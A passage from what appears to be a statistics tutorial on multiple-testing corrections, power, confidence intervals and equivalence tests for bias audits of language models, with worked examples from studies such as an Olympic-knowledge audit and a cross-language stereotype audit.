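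Each model had up to 108 tests of status, from twelve metrics on nine topics. In 108 tests, about five would fall below 0.05 by chance, and an average of about 0.1 would fall below 0.001. Abeliuk and colleagues focus on job advice because its effects were the largest, but uncorrected p-values don't account for that selection. GPT-4o mini gave high-status names more positive job advice (p < 0.001) and more helpful job advice (p < 0.05). Only the difference in positivity is much evidence by itself, and it reversed in Qwen 2.5, which was more positive towards low-status names.

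*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), which gives models stated personas, applied a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. Of 720 tests, 5 were significant before correction and 2 afterwards. Correcting within groups suits an audit in which each group is a separate question and the aim is to avoid any false claim about that group, but it doesn't limit errors across the groups. Even before correction, the 5 significant results are no more than chance would give, because 720 tests of unbiased models would produce about 36 at the 0.05 level and about 7 at the 0.01 level.

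### Testing groups before individual scores

Abeliuk and colleagues recommend that future audits use hierarchical FDR control, which Daniel Yekutieli proposed in 2008. The auditor arranges the tests in levels, for example with metrics above models, then tests whether each metric shows any bias and tests individual models on that metric only if it does.

The first stage needs one p-value for each metric. A common choice is the smallest BH-adjusted p-value among the metric's tests, known as the Simes p-value. In the example with two biased metrics and one unbiased one, the auditor applies BH to the three Simes p-values. The two biased metrics pass this stage easily, so the threshold for the third is 3/3 × 0.05 = 0.05. The unbiased metric therefore passes 5% of the time, compared with 20% when the auditor corrected all 18 tests together.

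The p-value of 0.03 from the first example would not be significant under this procedure. It was the only p-value below 0.05 on its metric, so the Simes p-value for that metric is above 0.05 and the auditor never tests the individual models. Hierarchical testing works best when bias tends to affect several models at once, and it can miss a bias that only one model has.

### Why an audit's tests are correlated

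The proof that BH controls the FDR assumes that the tests are independent. The tests in an audit usually aren't, because the models answer the same questions. If the sample happens to include several poorly documented women's events, all the models will do worse on women's events, and their knowledge-based scores will all move in the same direction.

In 2001 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that BH keeps the FDR at or below (m₀/m) × q even when the tests are correlated, provided the correlation takes a form called positive regression dependence. Here m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses among the m tests. Roughly, the condition means that when the p-value of a true null hypothesis is higher, the other p-values tend to be higher too. The exact definition uses sets of possible results that a result never leaves when any of its p-values rises. For every such set and every true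 null hypothesis, the probability that the results fall in the set, given that hypothesis's p-value, must not decrease as that p-value rises.

BH still controls the false-discovery rate under this kind of dependence because, when a true null hypothesis gets a very small p-value by chance, the other p-values also tend to be small. BH then rejects more hypotheses, so the false rejection is a smaller share of the total.

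One-sided tests often meet the condition. Lei (2026) notes in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that it holds for normally distributed test statistics if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. This is plausible when several models are tested on the same questions for bias in the same direction.

With two-sided tests, however, a smaller p-value for one model doesn't consistently go with smaller p-values for the others, even when the statistics are positively correlated. As Dobriban (2026) explains in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, this is because a two-sided p-value is small when the statistic is far from zero in either direction. Suppose an unbiased model's statistic has a mean of 0, a biased model's has a mean of 3, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If the first statistic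 is 2.5, the second averages 4.25. If the first is −2.5, the second averages 1.75. The unbiased model has the same p-value both times, but the biased model's p-value tends to be much smaller in the first case.

### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of BH that works under any dependence. The auditor runs BH with q divided by

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

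where m is the number of tests. For 18 tests, H is 3.495, so an auditor who wants an FDR of 5% runs BH at 0.0143.

H comes from dividing the range from 0 to q into m steps of width q/m and adding up a bound for each step. Under a true null hypothesis, the p-value falls in any one step with probability at most q/m. If it falls in step j, BH can reject the hypothesis only if it makes at least j rejections in total, so the false rejection is at most 1/j of the findings. Summed over the steps, each true null hypothesis contributes at most (q/m) × H to the FDR, so the m₀ true null hypotheses together contribute at most (m₀/m) × q × H. Ordinary BH at 0.05 on 18 tests therefore has an FDR of at most 17.5%, whatever the dependence between the tests.

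Reaching that limit would require the number of other findings to always match the step that the false one falls in, which is unlikely. Shang and Guo (2026) note in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* that the distributions known to attain the limit are far from normal.

In the earlier example with 18 invented p-values, ordinary BH had nine findings, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction keeps six of them. The sixth p-value, 0.004, is below its new threshold of 0.0048, but the seventh, 0.008, is above 0.0056, and no later p-value passes. Holm's method, which also works under any dependence, kept five.

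The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction can be stricter than methods that control the FWER. Its threshold for a single discovery among 18 tests is 0.0008, compared with 0.0028 for Bonferroni, and it stays stricter until the audit has at least four findings. An auditor who expects only a few biased scores and wants a guarantee that holds under any dependence between the tests should use Holm's method.

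### Bursts of false discoveries

Even when BH keeps the average share of findings that are false at q, correlation can make that share vary greatly between audits. If an auditor unknowingly tests 18 copies of one unbiased model on the same questions, all 18 p-values are identical, and BH rejects all 18 null hypotheses if that value is at or below 0.05. No false findings occur in 95% of such audits, and 18 occur in the other 5%, so the FDR is exactly 5%. With 18 independent tests of unbiased models, 5% of audits would also contain a false finding, but usually just one.

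In *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, Kluger and Owen (2021) simulated 22,283 tests, about 10% of which had real effects, and ran BH at q = 0.1 with four patterns of correlation. The FDR stayed below 0.1 in all four. When the tests were correlated only within blocks of 100, the share of findings that were false was usually close to its average. When the correlations came from a genetic dataset, in which three common factors affected tests throughout the family, the share was often small but occasionally very large, which Kluger and Owen call "bursty".

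A common factor is an influence that many tests share. In a bias audit, the question set is an obvious example, since it affects every model. Kluger and Owen find that bursts of false discoveries are worst when common factors are strong and real effects are rare, which could describe an audit of many similar models of which few are biased.

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains why the average is so much more stable than the individual results. For any cut-off fixed in advance, correlation does not change the expected share of true null hypotheses with p-values below it. Correlation therefore changes the FDR only through the cut-off that BH chooses from the data. When shared noise pushes many unbiased scores away from zero, false findings increase, but so do total rejections, so BH moves to a more lenient cut-off.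 The excess of small p-values is proportionally smaller there, which limits the rise in the share of findings that are false.

In one of Sun's simulations, 10,000 two-sided tests had typical correlations of about 0.1. The share of findings that were false averaged 9.0%, the same as for independent tests, but its standard deviation was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for independent tests. With stronger correlations taken from measurements of human liver tissue, the average was 8.0%, still below the nominal 10%. But in the worst fifth of the 1,000 simulated datasets, an average of 27% of the findings were false.

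Sun also proposes a way to estimate the share of false discoveries in a single dataset from the overall distribution of its test statistics. In a leukaemia study of 7,128 genes, BH at 0.1 made 1,579 discoveries, of which an estimated 54% were false. The method needs thousands of tests to estimate that distribution, so it would not help with a table of 18 tests.

In an audit, findings based on the same questions are weaker evidence together than their number suggests. If six models all show a significant gap on the same 169 questions, all six gaps may come from the same chance feature of those questions. Running the models on a second set of questions would test this.

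Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the common factors and removing them from the statistics before running BH. This is risky in a bias audit because the simplest version would subtract the models' average score, which would also remove any bias they share.

### How far BH can exceed its nominal level

BH does not always control the FDR for two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed statistics. Dobriban showed this in July 2026 with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. For about twenty years, statisticians had widely believed that BH controlled the FDR for these tests whatever the correlations, and simulations had supported the belief.

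In the counterexample, one common factor Z, a standard normal variable, affects every test. Each statistic is a mean plus a multiple of Z plus independent noise, scaled to have variance 1:

| Share of tests | Mean | Multiple of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (true null hypotheses) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1% (real effects) | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| 3% (real effects) | 4.4 | −0.72 |

When Z is 3, the statistics of the true null hypotheses average 0.9 instead of 0, and those of the real effects fall to averages of 1.5 and 2.24. Unbiased scores therefore look biased while real biases become harder to detect, and most of BH's rejections are false. Sun calculates that BH is conservative in the 94% of cases where Z is below 1.5, and that the whole excess comes from the other 6%.

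The excess is small. At q = 0.01, Dobriban proves that the FDR exceeds 0.0104 when the number of tests is large enough. In simulations with 5,000 and 10,000 tests, he could not distinguish the FDR from 0.01. With 20,000 tests it was 0.01036, clearly above the nominal level. The counterexample leaves open whether BH can also exceed the nominal level when there are few tests.

Lei shows that the excess can be larger. The table gives FDRs that BH can reach or come arbitrarily close to if the number of tests, the effects and the correlations are as unfavourable as his constructions allow:

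| Nominal FDR | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.280 |

The true worst case could be higher than these figures. The ratio of actual to nominal FDR grows without bound as the nominal level approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of q is always safe. Lei's one-sided construction needs negative correlations between the true nulls and the real effects, but his two-sided construction works with only positive correlations.

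*Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) gives a smaller example, with 199 true null hypotheses that have a correlation of 0.09 between each pair, and one strong real effect that has a correlation of −0.3 with each of them. For two-sided tests, the FDR is 0.994 times the nominal level at q = 0.05 and 1.003 times at q = 0.005, so correlations that are harmless at one level can push the FDR slightly above the nominal level at a stricter one.

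Wei also proves an upper limit on the FDR for normally distributed statistics with any correlations and any number of tests. The limit falls to zero as q does, but it is loose at ordinary levels. At q = 0.05 it is 41% for two-sided tests, and the limit of q × H from the Benjamini-Yekutieli argument is lower for fewer than about 1,900 tests. Shang and Guo prove a limit for statistics whose correlations fade with the distance between them, like those of neighbouring genes. It doesn't suit an audit table, because models that answer the same questions aren't ordered by distance in this way.

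For 18 two-sided tests, the proven limit on the FDR is 17.5%, but the excesses over the target level found so far are small and mostly involve very large families. The statistics in an audit are also only approximately normal, particularly when they come from a few dozen replies. An auditor can reasonably keep using ordinary BH and say that its guarantee is approximate when the tests share questions. An increase in the FDR from 5% to 6% matters much less than treating repeated replies as independent, which can produce false findings about half the time.

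### One shuffle for the whole table

A permutation test can allow for the correlation instead of assuming it away. The auditor uses the same shuffle for every test in the family. For the Olympic audit, the procedure would be:

1. For each question, toss one coin. If it lands heads, swap the men's and women's labels for that question in the results of all six models.
2. Recalculate every score in the table and divide each by its standard error, so that different metrics are comparable.
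3. Record the largest value in the table, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat these steps many times.
5. For each real score, find the share of tables, counting the real one, whose largest value is at least as large as that score. This share is the corrected p-value.

Each shuffle keeps all six models' replies to a question together, so if the models tend to err on the same questions, each shuffled table has the same kind of correlation as the real one. This method, called the Westfall-Young or maxT procedure, controls the FWER.

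Suppose six models answer the same ten questions, and each lists only the men's medallists in nine answers and only the women's in one. A two-sided binomial test gives each model a p-value of 22/1,024, or 0.021. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by six, which gives 0.129, however similar the models are.

The corrected p-value from the shared shuffle depends on how much the models' results overlap. If all six models gave the women's result on the same question, their results match on every question. Every shuffle then changes all six scores in the same way, and the corrected p-value stays at 0.021, which is correct because the six tests are really one test. If each model gave the women's result on a different question, at least one model reaches a split at least as uneven as nine to one in 92 of the 1,024 possible shuffles. The corrected p-value is then 0.090, still lower than Bonferroni's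 because the models agree on most questions.

Rahul and colleagues used simulated datasets in place of Holm's method. These datasets have the same advantage, because scores calculated from the same personas stay correlated.

The auditor can also use the shuffled tables to see how many false positives could occur together, by counting the scores in each table that would be significant without correction. With six identical sets of replies, about 2% of the shuffled tables would contain six such scores, and the rest would contain none. If the real table also has six, the auditor could report that chance produces the same pattern about 2% of the time.

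The method only works if the auditor has every model's reply to each question and the software applies the same swaps to every model. Many programs test each model separately with new random shuffles, which destroys the correlation. Fixing the random seed solves this only if every model's results list the same questions in the same order, including questions that a model didn't answer. The auditor can give unanswered questions a difference of zero, so swapping their labels has no effect.

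## Effect size, power and results that are not significant

A score without an asterisk in an audit table does not show that the model is unbiased, though readers often take it that way. A p-value bears only on whether a difference exists. An auditor also needs an estimate with a range around it to learn how large the difference could be, and a power calculation to learn whether the test could have found it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

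### What the Olympic audit could have detected

Biester makes the same inference in calling the models "equally knowledgeable" about men's and women's events because no knowledge-based score is significant. Whether the audit could have detected a gap depends on how much F1 varies from event to event, which Biester doesn't report. The calculations below assume a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for the weaker models. With 169 events for each gender, treated as unpaired, the standard error of a score is

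0.35 × √(2/169) = 0.038

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all audits would miss it, because the observed value falls below the true one half the time. Power reaches 80% when the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors from zero, since an estimate falls short by more than that only 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is therefore

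(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.038 = 0.11

No score in the column is half that large. If Llama 3.1 8B really scored 0.05 higher on women's events, this test would detect the gap in about 26% of audits. Raising that to 80% would take about 770 events for each gender, more than four times as many as the Games from 1988 to 2021 provided.

The assumption is too pessimistic for the strongest models. Mistral Large's scores average 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation can't be above 0.17, and the audit could detect a gap of about 0.05 in that model. A paired test would also detect smaller differences. If the two scores in a pair had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.027 and the minimum detectable difference to 0.075.

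### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true difference that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would not reject. When the estimate is roughly normal, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a score of −0.05, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.02. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a lead of 0.12 on women's events, or one extra wrong country in about every three replies about men's events. The 95% means that if many auditors repeated the audit on new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference.

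An interval also guards against the opposite mistake of assuming that a weak test has missed a real bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) studied gender bias in student essays under three conditions, with about 20 essays per gender in each. In the condition with a neutral language model, the gender difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not significant. The paper attributes this to insufficient power "rather than absent bias". Power was low, since samples of this size reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations, but low power is not evidence of bias. The 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.83, so even the direction of any difference is uncertain.

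A confidence interval should treat the data as paired if the test does. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models, but only 35 have 95% intervals that exclude zero. A likely reason is that the power analysis assumes McNemar's test, which uses the pairing of the prompts, whereas the intervals come from a formula for two independent samples. That formula usually gives intervals that are too wide for paired data.

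### Equivalence tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. An auditor can only show that the difference is too small to matter. To do so, the auditor has to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the results.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor tries to reject this assumption. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one against a difference at or below the lower margin and one against a difference at or above the upper margin. Requiring both to be significant at the 0.05 level is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided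 test leaves 5% at its own end.

Here are three of the Olympic knowledge-based scores tested against a margin of 0.05, chosen only for illustration:

| Model | Score | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Inside ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | 0.35 (assumed) | −0.11 to 0.01 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.35 (assumed) | −0.06 to 0.06 | No |
| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.17 (maximum) | −0.02 to 0.04 | Yes |

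Biester's conclusion therefore holds for Mistral Large at this margin, but the audit can't establish it for the two weaker models. GPT-4o mini's estimate is too imprecise to show equivalence, even though its score is exactly 0.00. Showing equivalence within 0.05 at a standard deviation of 0.35 would take about 840 events for each gender.

An ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. A difference can be significant and too large to count as equivalent, which is an ordinary finding of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran have examples of the other three in their study of applicants' names. They set their margins at the disparities that an earlier study of charitable aid had published:

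| Comparison | Largest difference compatible with the data | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, ranking | 0.052 places | 0.067 | Not significant, equivalent |
| Ratings of Black applicants | 0.084 points | 0.090 | Significant before correction, equivalent |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 places | 0.067 | Undecided |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 places | 0.067 | Undecided |

Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. A difference can be real and still be smaller than the equivalence margin. For lending and triage, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there is no penalty, because the tests could have missed one of the published size. Equivalence here means only that the difference is smaller than the one in the earlier study, and a smaller difference could still be harmful.

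The margin matters most when an audit decides whether a company may use a model. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that an ordinary test is poorly suited to such audits because a model passes unless the data prove a disparity, which small datasets rarely do. With very large datasets, models fail for trivial disparities. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm, and collecting more data helps a fair model pass. Where regulators have already set a tolerance, that tolerance can serve as the margin.

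In medicine, researchers can set a margin by asking patients what change they notice. People with back pain, for example, report feeling slightly better after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. When no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. With 100 people in each group, that gives a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. This is a poor rule for bias audits, because an auditor who collected less data would get a wider margin.

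Claims of equivalence without a margin are common in research on model compression, which stores a model with less numerical precision to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compression methods gave accuracies 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems.

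That number is too low because the formula accounts for the estimate straying too far in only one direction. When the true difference is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, so 2,730 problems give only about 60% power. Lakens's formula accounts for both directions and gives about 3,780 problems. The same calculation applies to audits that swap names. If a swap changes 5% of decisions, an audit needs about 1,070 pairs to show that approval rates differ by less than 2 points.

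A finding of equivalence also applies only to the model that the auditor tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit of investment decisions after a year and found a significantly different pattern of bias in a model whose name had not changed.

### An audit that measured its own noise

Auditors often translate an English bias test into other languages and interpret a lower score in those languages as less bias. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, asked how much of the difference is noise. The audit covered ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and eight languages. Its 362 English items included 200 from the StereoSet benchmark, 125 from the BBQ benchmark and 37 that Kumar wrote. Each item has a short context, a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Kumar used Google Translate to translate the items into the other seven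 languages.

Kumar scored each item by how likely the model finds the two continuations. If a and b are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word) of the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped continuation, the score is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model leans towards the stereotype. The average English score was 0.536, and every model scored lower in every other language. For each of the 70 combinations of model and language, Kumar subtracted each item's English score from its translated score and ran a sign-flip test on the differences, with 20,000 shuffles. After BH correction at 5%, 28 of the 70 drops were significant.

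Because the ten models read the same translations, Kumar repeated the test with the item as the unit, averaging each item's change over the ten models. This second test also compared the change with the change seen when the items were reworded but stayed in English. Kumar reworded them by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

| Language | Average drop | Models with a significant drop | Drop beyond rewording (95% interval) | Corrected p-value |
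|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.006 (−0.009 to 0.021) | 0.439 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.016 (0.000 to 0.032) | 0.050 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.018 (0.001 to 0.036) | 0.050 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.018 (0.003 to 0.034) | 0.038 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.025 (0.008 to 0.041) | 0.008 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.028 (0.010 to 0.046) | 0.008 |
| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.029 (0.015 to 0.043) | below 0.001 |

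The drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean are clear, and those in French, Chinese and Arabic are borderline. The Spanish result is undecided because its interval includes both zero and a drop as large as the average drop in Arabic.

Rewording alone moved a model's average English score up or down by about 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. The Spanish gap of 0.007 is no larger than this, so the two averages alone give no reason to think that Spanish differs from reworded English.

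A test that finds no shift in reworded English might be unable to detect shifts at all. Kumar checked this using the 30 combinations of a model and a rewording, because their true shifts are close to zero. Kumar added a shift of known size to one combination at a time and reran the whole procedure 200 times for each size. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in 19%. It gave no false positives in 34,800 tests of unshifted combinations.

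All seven average drops were 0.03 or less, a range in which this test misses many real shifts, so the 42 nonsignificant drops are weak evidence of stability. Kumar calculates that detecting a shift of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 850 items per language, even without correcting for multiple tests. The 125 BBQ items on their own produced no significant drop in any of the 70 combinations. However, the interval for their average drop runs from −0.009 to 0.033, which includes the 0.027 that Kumar found for StereoSet.

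A null result can also come from a programming error. In one common release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, and reading it as the stereotype reverses every item. When Kumar put this error and a similar one for BBQ back into the program, the English average fell to 0.490 and none of the 70 drops was significant. Reading a few items alongside their labels would reveal this mistake, but planted shifts would not, because the program adds them after it has read the labels.

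### Why significant estimates from weak tests are too large

Kumar warns that the drops that passed the test are probably overestimates. When a test has low power, an estimate has to be larger than the true value to be significant, so the significant estimates are mostly the ones that chance has inflated.

In Kumar's data, the differences between translated and English scores have a standard deviation of 0.208, which gives a standard error of 0.011 with 360 items. With 28 findings among 70 tests, the BH cut-off is p = 0.02, so an estimated drop must be at least 0.0255 to pass. If the true drop is 0.02, the estimate passes about 31% of the time, and the estimates that pass average about 0.033, more than 60% too high. A second auditor who repeated the test with new items would usually find a smaller drop and might conclude that the model had changed.

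*Contaminated Collaboration* has a more extreme case. In its control condition, with 20 essays per gender, the difference was 0.66 standard deviations (p = 0.045). With samples this small, only a difference of about 0.64 or more could be significant, so any significant estimate would have been large, whatever the true difference was. The paper advises caution about this result.

The average drops in Kumar's table avoid the problem because they include all ten models, not only those with significant results. After the test has selected a model, an auditor can estimate the size of its bias from new questions.

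### Why a lower average does not show less bias

Even a real, well-measured drop may not mean that the models have weaker preferences. Kumar's average falls towards 0.5 in other languages, but this could also happen if stronger preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

The second explanation fits better, because the preferences were about as strong after translation but fell on different items. The average distance of an item's score from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in most of the other languages. Hindi was lower, at 0.08, but only because its longer continuations dilute a one-word difference. An item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 for its reworded English score. Among items where a model leaned towards the stereotype in English, translation reversed the preference for 23% and neutralized it for 32%.

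One item contrasts an elderly woman who needs constant help with her new smartphone with one who sets it up herself. The model Aya-23 leaned towards the stereotype in English (0.83) and Chinese (0.88), but against it in Spanish (0.32). Averaging such reversals over many items produces a score near 0.5 even though the model is not neutral.

Poor translation explains only part of the drop. Kumar had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge whether each translation kept the contrast between the two continuations. It rated 69% as fully faithful, and the drop beyond the effect of rewording was almost the same for those items (0.018) as for all items (0.020). Scores were also stable within a language, with correlations of 0.84 for Hindi and 0.82 for Spanish when a model reworded the items in the same language. The models may hold different associations in each language, or translation may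 change what an item expresses in ways the judge missed. The data can't separate these explanations because all the models received the same translations.

### Gaps that are above zero by chance

Kumar's noise floor is positive, even though rewording does not push scores consistently up or down, because the floor measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. If a score has a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.011, its average distance from zero is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.009.

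The same thing happens to any unsigned score, such as the gap between the groups a model treats best and worst. Even if the model treats every group alike, chance will make some groups score higher than others. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries of this kind overstate the true differences, and that the error grows as the groups get smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If the auditor divides them into 15 equal age groups, the best and worst groups will differ by about 6 percentage points on average. With 40 equal language groups, the average gap will be about 12 points. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is more biased by language than by age.

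For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give an exact expression:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the squared standard error of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The observed variance between groups therefore averages 0.0032 although the true variance is zero, and subtracting the squared standard error removes this error on average. A bootstrap confidence interval needs a further correction, because resampling adds more noise. In 1,000 simulations of this case, the 95% interval for the variance with only the first correction never contained the true value. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the noise from resampling, the interval contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

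They then tested a model that predicts income from census records, in which the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data. Without these corrections, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to vary significantly by race and age. With them, the intervals included zero. For groups this small, that result leaves open whether the model treats them equally.

Label shuffling can give the baseline for any unsigned score, even when there is no formula for that baseline. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, measured how often language models refuse requests that would shift power, such as help with taking over a rival's position. They sent each model 576 such requests in eight languages and calculated the gap in refusal rate between the languages in which it refused most and least often. For the baseline, they randomly reassigned the model's eight verdicts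 on each request to the eight languages and recalculated the gap, 5,000 times per model. The average shuffled gap is the gap to expect if language made no difference.

| Model | Least refused language | Most refused language | Gap in points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | French, 6.1% | Swahili, 26.0% | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | German, 13.4% | French, 19.6% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
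| GPT-5.6 Terra | English, 6.8% | Swahili, 11.7% | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chinese, 0.5% | Swahili, 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chinese, 2.6% | French, 3.5% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

After BH correction, the gap was larger than chance would produce for 20 of the 22 models in this analysis. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused Swahili requests almost three times as often as Chinese ones, but this was only eight refusals against three. The gap for Qwen3.8 27B is significant, although chance alone would produce a gap about half as large.

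The shuffles stay within each request, so a request that a model refuses in all eight languages adds nothing to the gap expected by chance. A formula that used the same refusal probability for every request would overestimate that gap and could hide a real bias.

Martorell and colleagues needed an unsigned score because signed scores cancel out when averaged across models. Averaged over all the models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most 5 points for any type of request, although a single model's gap reached 20. They also used an unsigned score for nationality. They swapped the countries of the user and the person affected, counted the verdicts that moved towards refusal and those that moved away, and divided the absolute difference between the two counts by their sum. If a model changes only four verdicts and each is equally likely to go either way, this score averages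 0.375. With 100 changed verdicts, it averages about 0.08.

Martorell and colleagues therefore subtract each model's expected value from its score. As a check, they swapped two neutral countries, where they expected no consistent bias, and the average excess over chance was −0.004. When they swapped the American and Chinese sides, the average excess was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.19.

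## Testing whether one model is more biased than another

In the Olympic audit, Biester tested each score against zero but did not test one model against another. In the implicit-ambiguous column, Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.11 has an asterisk and GPT-4o mini's 0.03 does not, but that alone does not show that the Llama model is more biased.

In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two effects differ. A post with almost the same title on Gelman's blog gives an example. The estimated effect is 25 in one experiment and 10 in another, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not (p = 0.32). The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it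 is not significant (p = 0.29).

The problem also affects results far from the cut-off. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers would treat as no evidence and strong evidence. The two estimates are about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero.

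As before, comparing two Olympic scores requires an assumption about how much each varies between replies. With a standard deviation of 0.45 for every model, and ignoring that the models answered the same questions, three comparisons come out as follows:

| Models and implicit scores | Replies | Difference | Standard error | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.11*) and GPT-4o mini (0.03) | 85 and 52 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
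| GPT-4o (0.28*) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.11*) | 24 and 85 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (0.29*) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.11*) | 90 and 85 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

The asterisks are a poor guide to whether two models differ. The evidence of a difference is weakest for the only pair in which just one model has an asterisk, and strongest for a pair in which both do. GPT-4o's score is more than twice Llama 3.1 8B's, but it is based on about 24 replies. If the standard deviation were 0.35 instead of 0.45, the p-value for that comparison would be 0.04, and the p-value for Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o mini would still be 0.19.

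### Swapping the model labels

To compare two models directly, the auditor calculates each model's bias on each question, subtracts one from the other and tests the differences. Suppose two models answer the same eight questions, with these bias scores in thirds:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
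| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's average bias is 0.54 and model B's is 0.29. Sign-flip tests against zero give p-values of 0.047 for A and 0.22 for B, but these tests don't compare the models with each other. The direct test randomly swaps the labels "A" and "B" within each question. Zmigrod and colleagues state its null hypothesis as independence between a system's label and its results, so under the null each swap has probability 1/2. Swapping the labels on the two tied questions changes nothing. The other six differences all have the same sign, so only 2 of their 64 possible swap patterns give an average difference as large as the observed one, and the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

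Shuffling all 16 scores freely would hide the gap, as it did between men's and women's events, and give a p-value of about 0.4. Yeh gives a formula for how much the pairing helps. If the two models' averages have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the squared standard error of the difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂

If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.8, an auditor who ignores the pairing overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of 2.24. Yeh found correlations of 0.8 or more in 13 of 40 comparisons between versions of one system, so pairing should help most when an auditor compares a model with a fine-tuned version of it.

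By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes 2(1 − r) times as many questions as detecting a bias of 0.1 in one model, or twice as many if the models' scores are uncorrelated (r = 0). Differences between models are also usually smaller than the biases, so an audit with enough questions to detect bias may have too few to compare models.

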